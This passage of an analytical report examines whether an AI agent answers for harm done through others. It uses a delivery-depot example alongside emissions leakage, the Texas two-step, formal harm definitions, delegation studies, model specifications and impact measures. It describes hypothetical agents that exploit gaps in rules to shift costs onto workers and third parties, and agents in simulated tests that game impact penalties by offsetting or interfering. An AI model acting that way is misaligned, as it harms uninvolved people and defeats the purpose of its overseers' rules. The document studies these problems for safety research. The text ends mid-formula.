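| Simulation | 96% | 83% |
| Range estimated from plant data | 41% to 218% | 17% to 177% |

Under their assumptions, Lo Prete and colleagues find signs of some leakage in the plant data for both years, but the ranges are too wide to show whether the programme lowered total emissions. They are also cautious about the cause. Gas plants in California ran less during the day, while the increase at coal plants elsewhere was larger in the evening. If coal power had simply replaced California's gas power, the two changes should have happened at about the same hours. California was also building a lot of solar power in these years, which makes the programme's effect hard to isolate.

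The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), had already rejected the charge in its February 2020 *Review of Potential for Resource Shuffling in the Electricity Sector*, saying it had found no evidence of shuffling. Emissions from the electricity that California used fell by 30% between 2013 and 2017, and emissions across the western grid fell too.

A fall in emissions across the whole grid doesn't rule out shuffling, because emissions might have fallen further without it. CARB itself attributes part of the decline to cheaper gas and renewable energy. Its better evidence is that two-thirds of the coal capacity once contracted to California had closed, since a plant that had only changed customers would still be running. But some of those plants might have closed without the programme. The comparison with plants in other regions is a better way to estimate the programme's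 effect, though the estimate is imprecise.

CARB also notes that leakage can occur without shuffling. In 2015 it found leakage in a regional electricity market whose accounting missed some emissions caused by sales to California, and the market's operator changed the accounting in late 2018. Utilities can therefore obey a ban on shuffling while emissions still rise elsewhere.

### Injury claims in a new company

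The harm from shuffled electricity is spread across everyone affected by the climate, but a manoeuvre that lawyers call the Texas two-step harms identifiable people. CertainTeed, an American maker of building products, used asbestos for decades. By 2019 it had spent about $2 billion on more than 300,000 lawsuits and faced about 60,000 more.

The Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Michael Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026) describes how CertainTeed used a Texas law to split itself into two companies. One of them, DBMP, received all the asbestos claims, $25 million in cash and a business worth about $150 million. The other took the CertainTeed name and nearly everything else, and promised to pay whatever DBMP owed. DBMP then filed for bankruptcy, which automatically halted the lawsuits against it. A court order extended the halt to the new CertainTeed, which was solvent and hadn't filed for bankruptcy.

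Because of the promise, the same money is still available to pay the claims, but the claimants lose time and the chance to put their case to a jury. Michael Herlihy breathed in asbestos while sharpening saw blades from a CertainTeed plant. Doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, in 2023, when DBMP had been in bankruptcy for three years. DBMP has promised that the pending claims of people who die while they wait will keep their full value. The company's side argues that bankruptcy lets it set up one trust that treats present and future claimants alike and pays every valid claim.

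Courts have not settled whether the two-step is legal. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one against letting Herlihy's suit proceed, but it did not decide that question. The Third Circuit requires a company to be in financial distress before it can file for bankruptcy in good faith, as JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Denial of Stay Relief in Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* notes. That court has twice dismissed filings by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary on that ground, according to the University of Illinois College of Law (2026).

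Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit 'Two-Step' Bankruptcy* reports that on June 1, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the first two-step, which Georgia-Pacific carried out in 2017. Critics were asking the Court to rule again in November, according to Law360's *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step*. A bankruptcy judge has called for a trial on whether DBMP's creation was a fraudulent transfer, according to ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value*. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would require courts to presume bad faith in such filings and bar courts from shielding solvent parent companies.

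### How the law looks past the paper

Under the doctrine of substance over form, courts can apply a law to the economic effect of a transaction and ignore its label. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a woman had set up a company, used it to pass shares to herself at a lower tax rate, and dissolved it within a week. She had followed the wording of the tax statute, but the US Supreme Court ruled that the shares were taxable as an ordinary dividend. A reviewer who took this approach at the depot would count the unpaid unloading as extra work for the warehouse workers.

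The disadvantage is that people can disagree about the substance. In the DBMP case, the majority took the new CertainTeed's promise to pay as a sign that all the assets were still within the claimants' reach. The dissenting judge, Robert King, took the same promise as a sign that DBMP did not need bankruptcy, and called the filing a sham.

A court can also treat a series of linked steps as one transaction. King pointed out that the two new companies were Texas entities for less than four hours before they moved to other states. If one ignores the steps in between, a solvent company put only its asbestos claimants through bankruptcy. But someone has to decide which steps belong together. If the depot agent had suggested that the contractor stop unloading, a court could easily treat that and the price cut as one transaction. If the contractor thought of it alone a month later, treating them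 as one would make the delivery company responsible for a decision it had no part in.

Regulators often use default values when they cannot trace a source. California, for example, assigns a standard emission rate to imported power of unknown origin. Suppose this default is 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour and the coal plant in the example emits 1. If the plant sells its power without naming the source, the importer records 400 tonnes a day instead of 1,000. Lo Prete and colleagues suggest that limiting importers' ability to claim the default might reduce leakage. A default of 1 would remove the reason to hide coal power, but it would overcharge any clean producer that could not afford the paperwork to prove its source. At the depot, the company could assume that half of any cut to a supplier's price falls on its workers unless the supplier shows otherwise. The true figure is 30%, so this would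 overstate the harm, and small suppliers would struggle to prove the lower figure.

The broadest answer is a general anti-avoidance rule, which covers schemes nobody has thought of yet. The British one, in the Finance Act 2013, applies to tax arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Under such rules, it usually also matters whether avoiding tax was a main purpose of the arrangement. CARB's ban has a similar test, since it defines shuffling as a plan to substitute cleaner power "in order to reduce a compliance obligation".

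A test of intent fits AI agents badly, because an agent can shift costs onto third parties without intending to evade the rule. It would be safer to ask whether an action defeats the rule's purpose, whatever the agent's reason for taking it.

Another approach, which Partnoy attributes to the legal scholar Annelise Riles, is to make arbitrage more expensive. Riles doubts that countries can remove every gap by agreeing on the same rules, because regulators are always at least a step behind the market. The delivery company could raise the cost by requiring a manager to review every renegotiation with a supplier. If the reviews cost 65 a day, squeezing the contractor would again cost 85, and the agent would reorganise the routes instead. The reviews would also delay price changes that hurt nobody.

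### Precise rules or broad standards?

A precise rule, like a speed limit, fixes in advance what people may do, while a standard, like a duty to drive safely, leaves more for someone to judge afterwards. The depot's rule is precise, but a standard might forbid the agent to save money at other people's expense. That standard would cover the contractor's withdrawal of unloading even if no one had foreseen it, but the agent could no longer be sure which actions a reviewer would accept.

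Suppose the company adopts this standard and subtracts a penalty of 120 from the agent's score whenever a reviewer finds a breach. Reviewers always notice a pay cut, and they penalise squeezing the contractor 70% of the time. On average, squeezing now scores

80 − 0.7 × 120 = −4.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly penalise reorganising the routes 10% of the time, that option scores 20 − 0.1 × 120 = 8, and the agent chooses it. At 20%, it scores −4, so the agent does better by doing nothing, and the company loses a real saving that would have hurt nobody.

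If reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, no penalty leads the agent to reorganise. At any penalty below 120 the agent prefers squeezing to reorganising, and at any penalty above 100 reorganising scores below zero. A standard therefore works only if reviewers can reliably tell a harmful saving from a harmless one.

CARB combined the two approaches by banning shuffling in fairly broad terms and listing safe harbours, which are types of transaction that never count as shuffling. They include short-term sales through the California grid operator's markets and purchases that the state's renewable energy rules require. Utilities need this certainty to trade every day. But an optimiser may look for a way to fit a harmful trade into a safe harbour, and an AI agent can search through many more versions of a trade than a compliance department can.

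Tax authorities reduce the uncertainty of broad standards by ruling on some transactions before they happen. An agent could likewise ask its manager before acting, although in the SABench tests of office agents, confirming changes first also lowered task success. The depot manager could give a useful answer only if the agent told her how the contractor was likely to make up the lost money.

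## When does harm through an intermediary count as the agent's own?

A reviewer who judges the scheduling agent by a broad standard has to decide whether the unpaid unloading was the agent's doing or the contractor's. The agent only cut a payment, and the contractor decided how to make up the money. Computer scientists have written formal definitions of harm that cover such cases, but the result depends on what one compares the outcome with and how one treats the contractor's decision.

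### Comparing the outcome with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build on a widely held view in philosophy, that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To apply this, one has to choose a default action for the comparison, such as doing nothing or following the usual practice. Let U(a) be how well off a person is after the agent's action a, and U(ā) how well off they would have been after the default action ā. The harm is

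h(a) = the expected value of max{0, U(ā) − U(a)}.

It is an expected value because nobody can be certain what would have happened under the default. Taking the maximum with 0 leaves out cases where the action helped, so one patient's recovery cannot cancel another's death.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients live. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient, compared with 0 for treatment 1.

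To make an agent take this into account, they subtract a penalty from its objective:

V(a) = U(a) − λh(a).

Richens and colleagues call V the harm-penalised utility, and λ is again a penalty per unit of harm. Any λ above 0 favours treatment 1, although an agent that only counted survivors would have no reason to prefer it. They also prove that objectives based on outcomes alone cannot reliably avoid such harm. If the outcome matters enough to the person, there is always some change in circumstances after which the agent may choose a more harmful action over one that would serve the person at least as well. Penalising harm can reduce it greatly with little loss of benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit of treatment by only 2%.

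In their formula, U belongs to the person whom the agent might harm. The scheduling agent works for the company, so a version for the depot would take the company's net gain and subtract λ times the harm to the workers. Compared with leaving everything as it was, cutting warehouse pay harms the workers by 100 and squeezing the contractor harms them by 30. The agent chooses to reorganise the routes only if

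80 − 30λ < 20, which means λ > 2.

Counting the workers' indirect harm dollar for dollar would therefore not change the agent's choice. Most of the contractor's loss falls on people this penalty doesn't cover, and adding up harm to different groups raises its own problems.

The calculation also assumes that the contractor is certain to stop unloading. If the chance is one in two, the expected harm is 15, and λ has to exceed 4. If the agent assumes that the contractor will carry on as before, the expected harm is 0 and no penalty changes its choice. But if the contractor does stop because of the price cut, the agent's choice has done a harm of 30 however unlikely that seemed beforehand, although the likelihood does affect what the agent should have chosen.

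### Direct and indirect paths

The agent's action (A) can affect how well off the workers are (Y) either directly or through what the contractor does about the unloading (Z). Richens and colleagues measure harm along each path by replacing the action with the default on that path only.

- For direct harm, restore the contractor's payment but keep its response as it was. The workers still unload the lorries, so the direct harm is 0.
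- For indirect harm, let the contractor respond as if its payment had never changed, and leave everything else alone. The workers stop unloading and are 30 better off, so the indirect harm is 30.
- For total harm, restore the payment and let everyone respond. This also gives 30.

If the agent had cut the workers' pay instead, the direct harm would have been 100. A direct harm constraint applies only to harm along the arrow from A to Y.

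Ignoring the other path makes sense in some cases. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the total harm is 0, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues leave out Alice's effect on Eve, which makes the theft harmful. They suggest the same approach whenever one wants to know how harmful an action is independent of how other people respond.

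Leaving out other people's choices works in Alice's case because Eve's response hides the harm that Alice did. At the depot, however, this approach would wrongly clear the agent completely, because the harm reaches the workers through the contractor's response.

Richens and colleagues accept that no single measure of harm fits every case. They compare two stories with the same causal diagram. In one, Alice robs Bob of $1, which prevents Eve from robbing him of $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice can spare him only by shooting him. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery but, all things considered, not in the shooting. Since the diagram is the same in both stories, somebody has to decide which causal paths matter. The delivery company made that decision when it wrote a rule about the agent's own actions.

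### Causing an outcome below a default level

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, they ask whether the outcome would have been better under the alternative, but they may hold some other actual facts fixed. This deals with cases like the stolen golf clubs. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the cannonball did not kill him, and with that fact held fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack. The heart attack therefore caused his death.

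The default level depends on the setting. An American waiter can usually expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him. In a European country where tips are unusual, a customer who leaves none fails to benefit the waiter but doesn't harm him.

Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which adds the requirement that the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. In their example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path. The collision is 8 seconds away, but the rules give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If its only other option was to hit the stationary car, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that it could have alerted him, and that he would have avoided both the stationary car and the fence. If he is right, it strictly harmed him.

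The table applies both definitions to the squeezed contractor example. Unless a row says otherwise, the default action is to leave the payment unchanged, and the default level for the workers is an ordinary day without unpaid unloading.

| What one assumes about the depot | Total harm to workers (Richens and colleagues) | Verdict of Beckers and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| The payment would otherwise have stayed the same | 30 | Strict harm |
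| The agent's only other option was to cut the workers' pay | 0 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| The contractor had already stopped unloading | 0 | No harm |
| The contractor would have stopped a moment later for another reason | 0 | Harm |
| Unpaid unloading is a normal part of the job | 30 | No harm |

The company would probably offer the second row as its defence, since the workers would have lost 100 from a pay cut but lost only 30 from the squeeze. This defence fails for the same reason that the car manufacturer's might. The agent had a third option, reorganising the routes, and the workers would have lost nothing from it.

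Each group criticises the choices that the other leaves to the modeller. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no principled way to choose the paths, so a modeller can pick whichever ones produce the desired verdict. They also point out that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. Yet a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that triggers a rare allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues would handle this case by setting the default to no treatment.

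They reply that the definition by Beckers and colleagues counts some decisions as harmful when they are not. Suppose a soldier is drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot him if his officer stays on the bank, and another will shoot him if the officer swims out to him. The officer decides to stay, and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had swum out. But if one holds fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death.

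The depot case doesn't depend on such contrived facts. Given the ordinary assumptions in the first row, the agent harmed the workers under both definitions. So did the contractor, because it could have gone on unloading at its own expense. Neither definition divides responsibility between the two.

### Removing the incentive to use a path

One might try to solve the problem by training an agent so that it never gains from a harmful path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. It suits parts of the world they call delicate, meaning hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs.

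An ordinary agent maximises U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the state of the delicate part after action a. With a path-specific objective, the agent maximises

U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the state the delicate part would have had after a default action. The agent gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing Z.

In the simplest test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The agent they designed treats the person's position as "delicate" and calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still there. Pushing therefore gains nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent uses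 the short path.

At the depot, the obvious choice for the delicate part is who unloads the lorries, but this choice does not prevent the workers from losing 30. The company saves 100 by paying the contractor less, and it would save the same 100 if the contractor went on unloading. Squeezing the contractor therefore scores 80 under either objective. The agent never had an incentive to make the workers unload, so there is no incentive to remove.

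The method could even make matters worse. Suppose the extra unloading tired the workers so much that late deliveries cost the company 70 a day. An ordinary agent would expect to net only 10 from squeezing the contractor, so it would reorganise the routes instead. An agent that ignored all effects of the unloading would still value squeezing the contractor at 80 and would choose to do it.

The company could make the contractor's payment the delicate part instead. The agent would then score a price cut as if the payment had not changed, so the cut would count as saving nothing while still costing 20 to negotiate. This would stop the agent from squeezing the contractor, but it would also stop price cuts that hurt nobody, such as when the contractor has found a cheaper route and is willing to share the saving.

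Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They tested the method on a simulated article recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the system picked articles at random, and they drifted faster when it predicted users' tastes well. The contractor's willingness to unload is unstable in the same way, since any large enough price cut threatens it.

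The designer also needs to know what Z would have been under the default action. The designer generally cannot learn this from experiments alone when effects unfold over several steps, and so needs a simulation or further assumptions. At the depot, the designer would need a model of how the contractor runs its business.

### Intention, omission and other people's choices

Farquhar and colleagues describe their agent as not intending to affect the delicate state. Moral philosophers have long debated how much a lack of intent should excuse. Under the doctrine of double effect, a pilot may sometimes bomb a weapons factory knowing that people nearby will die, but he may not kill the same people to spread terror. A common test for intent is whether the plan would still work if the harm did not happen.

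The depot agent's plan would still work if the contractor went on unloading, so the workers' loss of 30 is a side effect. The contractor's initial loss is a means, because the company saves money by taking 100 from the contractor. The doctrine excuses a side effect only if the good is important enough to justify the harm, and most versions also require that there is no less harmful way to achieve it. The price cut gains the company 100 but costs other people 100, and the company could have reorganised its routes instead.

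Another distinction is between doing harm and allowing it, and most people think it is worse to drown someone than to fail to rescue them. James Rachels challenged this in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) with two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but his cousin slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels argued that Jones is no better than Smith, so the difference between doing and allowing cannot matter in itself. His critics reply that a difference can matter in some cases without mattering in every case.

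The price cut is hard to describe as merely allowing harm, because the harm would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. The company might say that it only stopped providing a benefit, since it never owed the contractor the old price. That defense depends on what counts as the default, as does the claim that a waiter was never owed a tip, and it is stronger against the contractor than against the workers, whose jobs did not include unloading.

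The company's better argument is that the contractor made its own choice. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when a second person freely and deliberately takes advantage of a situation, lawyers and ordinary people usually treat that person's act as the cause of the harm. If a shop sells someone a kitchen knife and he stabs his neighbour with it, the shop did not kill the neighbour. But a choice made under strong pressure is not fully free, and some duties exist to guard against what other people will do. A house-sitter who leaves the front door open is responsible for the burglary, even though the burglar acted freely.

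How far the contractor's choice clears the company therefore depends on whether the contractor had other customers or enough profit to absorb the loss.

### Should an agent answer only for its own acts?

The best case for limiting the agent's duty to its own acts is that a narrow duty is clearer and respects the contractor. A supervisor can check what the agent did more easily than why the contractor stopped unloading. The contractor runs its own business and is entitled to decide where to economise, and an agent that tried to predict and prevent every bad decision by a supplier would be treating the supplier as a tool.

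The most serious worry is that an agent that had to answer for everything other people did after it acted would have a reason to control them. It might inspect the contractor's books, dictate how the contractor treats its drivers, or refuse orders that someone might later misuse. Bernard Williams made a related point against utilitarianism in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free the rest if a visitor called Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought that Jim probably should accept, but he objected to any theory on which Jim, if he refused, would be responsible for the deaths in the same way as the man who fired.

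The best reply is that the depot agent doesn't need to police anyone. A duty to stop other people from doing harm might require inspections and threats, but a duty not to set off harm requires the agent only to leave the payment unchanged. Respect for the contractor's choice also doesn't justify harm to the workers, who had no choice. And the duty can be reasonably clear if it covers only what a competent person in the trade would expect. Such a person would expect a haulage firm under financial pressure to cut its services, but not to start stealing parcels.

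This reply needs a limit too, because ordinary business decisions predictably hurt people. If the company switches to a better haulage firm, the old firm's drivers may lose work, and few people would want to forbid that. It seems reasonable to count harm through an intermediary as the agent's own when the agent's act triggers it, a competent person would expect it, and a less harmful option was available at a tolerable cost. The unpaid unloading meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on whether the company should have to give up 60 a day to spare the workers a loss of 30 and other people a loss of 70.

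Counting indirect harm at a discount, as a compromise, would make the route through the contractor even more attractive. If indirect harm to the workers counts for half, λ has to exceed 4 instead of 2 before the agent changes its plan.

### How people judge those who delegate

People tend to blame someone less for harm done through somebody else. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia et al., 2009), participants judged a drug company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. In one version, the company raised the price to $9. In the other, it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Participants who read only one version judged the company less harshly when it had sold the rights, even though patients paid more. When participants compared the two versions, they judged selling the rights more harshly.

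Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied the same tendency with real money. In groups of four, one player could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and a partner 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also let the partner decide, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the two recipients could then pay to punish the others. Recipients mostly punished whoever had made the final choice, so players who delegated largely escaped punishment. About 55% of players delegated when punishment was possible, compared with about 17% when it was not, so avoiding blame was evidently a large part of the reason to delegate.

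Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found that observers punished a player less for keeping money from a poorer one when the player acted through an intermediary, even a completely passive one. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), some participants decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

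Machines can play the same role. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they set a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. They did not have to tell the machine to lie. The delivery company's instruction to save $100 a day is the same kind of goal.

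These experiments used small sums or imaginary cases, and they show how people assign blame, not how they should. But the reversal in the drug study suggests that some of the leniency comes from not thinking about the alternative. A depot supervisor who sees only a lower haulage bill is like the participants who read only one version. She would probably judge the price cut more strictly if she compared its final burdens with those of reorganising the routes. Developers train language models partly on human judgments, so models might learn the same leniency, although none of these studies tested that.

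The law has its own reasons to hold people responsible when they act through an agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare AI agents with human agents, who act for a principal such as an employer or client. If a principal allows a human agent to spend $100 on a delivery and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. An AI agent cannot be disciplined this way, because software cannot pay or go to prison.

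The law also expects human agents to fill gaps in their instructions with what they can reasonably take their authority to include. The manager never mentioned the contractor, so whether the scheduling agent had authority to renegotiate its contract is at least arguable. A human agent's duty of loyalty would not settle the matter in the workers' favour, because that duty is owed to the principal, who gains from the cut. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to the third parties with whom agents deal. They propose, among other things, that an agent should disclose whom it acts for, so that the right party can be held liable. At the depot, the contractor would then know whom to hold to its agreement, but the drivers and warehouse workers are not parties to it.

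### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, generally treats direct harm as worse than harm that other people freely do with Claude's help, but it counts both. It says Claude should weigh whether it would be the immediate cause, along with how likely and severe the harm is and how many people it affects. It also sets a higher standard for what Claude does on its own initiative than for what someone has asked it to do.

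These two principles conflict at the depot. The harm to the workers is less serious because it depends on the contractor's free choice. But the agent should take more care because the manager asked only for a saving, and putting pressure on the contractor was the agent's own idea. The drivers' 50 would also count, because the constitution covers the wellbeing of third parties.

Anthropic takes a position close to the reply above on policing the world. It wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and it puts many limits on Claude intervening to prevent harms that nobody has asked it to address. The few absolute prohibitions in the constitution also restrict only Claude's own actions. For example, Claude must never help with a biological weapons attack, but it is not directed to prevent such attacks by whatever means it can. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution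 for its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it, which could matter if a company runs its depot on a specialised model.

OpenAI's equivalent is its published rules of conduct, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. That wording does not distinguish between harm the model causes directly and harm that occurs through someone else. On a natural reading, it covers the unpaid unloading if the agent could have predicted it.

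The 2025 version is more explicit about harm that a model enables others to cause. It lists harmful instructions as a separate risk because a model can cause harm by doing what someone asks, such as giving advice that helps a user carry out a violent act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

Care, another of the five values, covers people outside the conversation because it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also says that models acting as agents should carefully control real-world side effects when they fill in details their instructions leave open. The choice of whose payment to cut is one such detail.

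Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that several considerations already settle many of the examples in the new Spec, so the examples teach a model little about difficult cases. The depot is a difficult case under both companies' rules. The manager asked for the saving, the price cut is legal, and the harm depends on a decision the contractor has not yet made. The delivery company could make the case easier by stating in its own instructions that work a contractor passes on to the warehouse counts as work the agent added.

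## Do impact measures detect harm done through others?

The tests of harm in the previous section work only after someone has decided whose losses count and how they might be harmed. An impact measure is meant to avoid that step by penalizing an agent for how much it changes the world, or what can be done in it, relative to a baseline. An agent that had to keep its impact low might avoid harming the contractor, the drivers and the workers even if nobody had mentioned them.

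### Low impact instead of a list of harms

An early proposal of this kind came from Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They were worried about AI systems powerful enough to pursue simple goals in disastrous ways, such as filtering spam by shutting down the internet. The designers could forbid each disaster they thought of, but the list would have to grow as the system became more powerful. The proposed AI would instead maximise

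U = u − μR,

where u scores its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. The task score has an upper limit, so no amount of success can make up for an unlimited impact.

Defining R is difficult because every action changes something, if only the positions of atoms, and small changes can alter the weather months later. One of their suggestions, called "twenty billion questions", is to describe the world by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then

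R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

where V is a complete set of answers, X means that someone switched the AI on, and ¬X means that nobody did. The maximum is over all possible sets of answers. An AI that was taking over the world would disturb many of these facts.

An agent that takes $100 a day from a haulage firm would hardly register on an impact measure designed to prevent catastrophes. That isn't a fault, given the measure's purpose, but a measure for the depot would need to include much more local facts, such as the drivers' pay. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. If agents at fifty companies each cost their contractors' drivers $50 a day, the drivers would lose $2,500 a day in total, although each agent's impact was small.

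### What counts as having no impact?

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the agent's reward at each step is

r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d is a measure of the difference between them, and β sets the size of the penalty. The designer can choose the baseline and the measure of difference separately, and each choice can go wrong in its own way.

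The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. But Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that an agent penalised for any difference from that state would also resist changes made by nature or other people. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this behaviour, which they call interference, in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square, which it can reach just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, both main measures they tested led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the world could never return to its starting state once the customer ate it.

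An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for it. But this baseline creates a different problem in another test, where a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as an impact for as long as it stays intact. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

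*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent incurs one penalty for rescuing the vase. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The agent also has no reason to take the sushi, because doing nothing lets the customer eat it. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline performed well in both tests.

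The simple version misses delayed effects. Once an agent has dropped a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whether or not the agent acts again. The usual solution is an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens if the agent takes the action now and does nothing afterwards. The agent compares this with a simulation in which it does nothing at all.

Even with rollouts, an agent may have no reason to undo the effects of its actions. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops. Once the door is open, that becomes the default, so the agent doesn't close it, even though closing it would be a useful form of offsetting. Similarly, the scheduling agent would have no incentive to restore the contractor's payment after the workers had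 started unloading the lorries.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash, so an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if the warehouse would have no rota without the scheduling agent, many bad rotas would look harmless.

### Does the baseline include the contractor's response?

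Suppose the agent cuts the contractor's payment on Monday, and the contractor stops unloading on Thursday. Whether the stoppage counts as part of the agent's impact depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the agent compares | Does the workers' unloading count? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Thursday's depot with the depot before the agent arrived | Yes, but it would also count if the contractor had stopped for its own reasons |
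| Inaction | Thursday's depot with the depot if the agent had never acted | Yes, for as long as it lasts |
| Stepwise inaction, without rollouts | Each day, acting with doing nothing that day | No |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | On Monday, the week after a price cut with the week after doing nothing | Yes, if the agent predicts it |

In the third row, Monday's comparison is too early to include the contractor's response. By Thursday the contractor has decided to stop unloading and will do so regardless of what the agent does that day, so the baseline already includes the stoppage.

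Turner and colleagues wanted the stepwise baseline to allow for other people's responses. This makes sense when a supervisor corrects the agent's mistake, because the agent should then accept the correction as its new baseline. At the depot, though, the harm reaches the workers through such a response, and the agent accepts that as its new baseline too.

Rollouts solve this only if they run long enough and predict the contractor's behaviour. The planning agents in Turner and colleagues' experiments looked nine steps ahead. If each step were a day, they would miss a contractor's decision to withdraw a service after two weeks. The inaction baseline also requires a prediction of the contractor's behaviour, since nobody can observe what the contractor would have done at the old price.

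### Measuring the difference

An impact measure consists of a baseline and a measure of difference from it. Even if the baseline includes the contractor's response, the measure of difference may give that response a weight of zero.

One simple measure is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability:

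d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each of the N possible states x, and a gain for one state does not cancel a loss for another.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either intact or broken, so the room has eight possible states. With all three intact, the agent can reach all eight by choosing which vases to break. After one vase breaks, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After all three break, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 7/8, or 0.875.

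Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best score the agent could achieve on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

P(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

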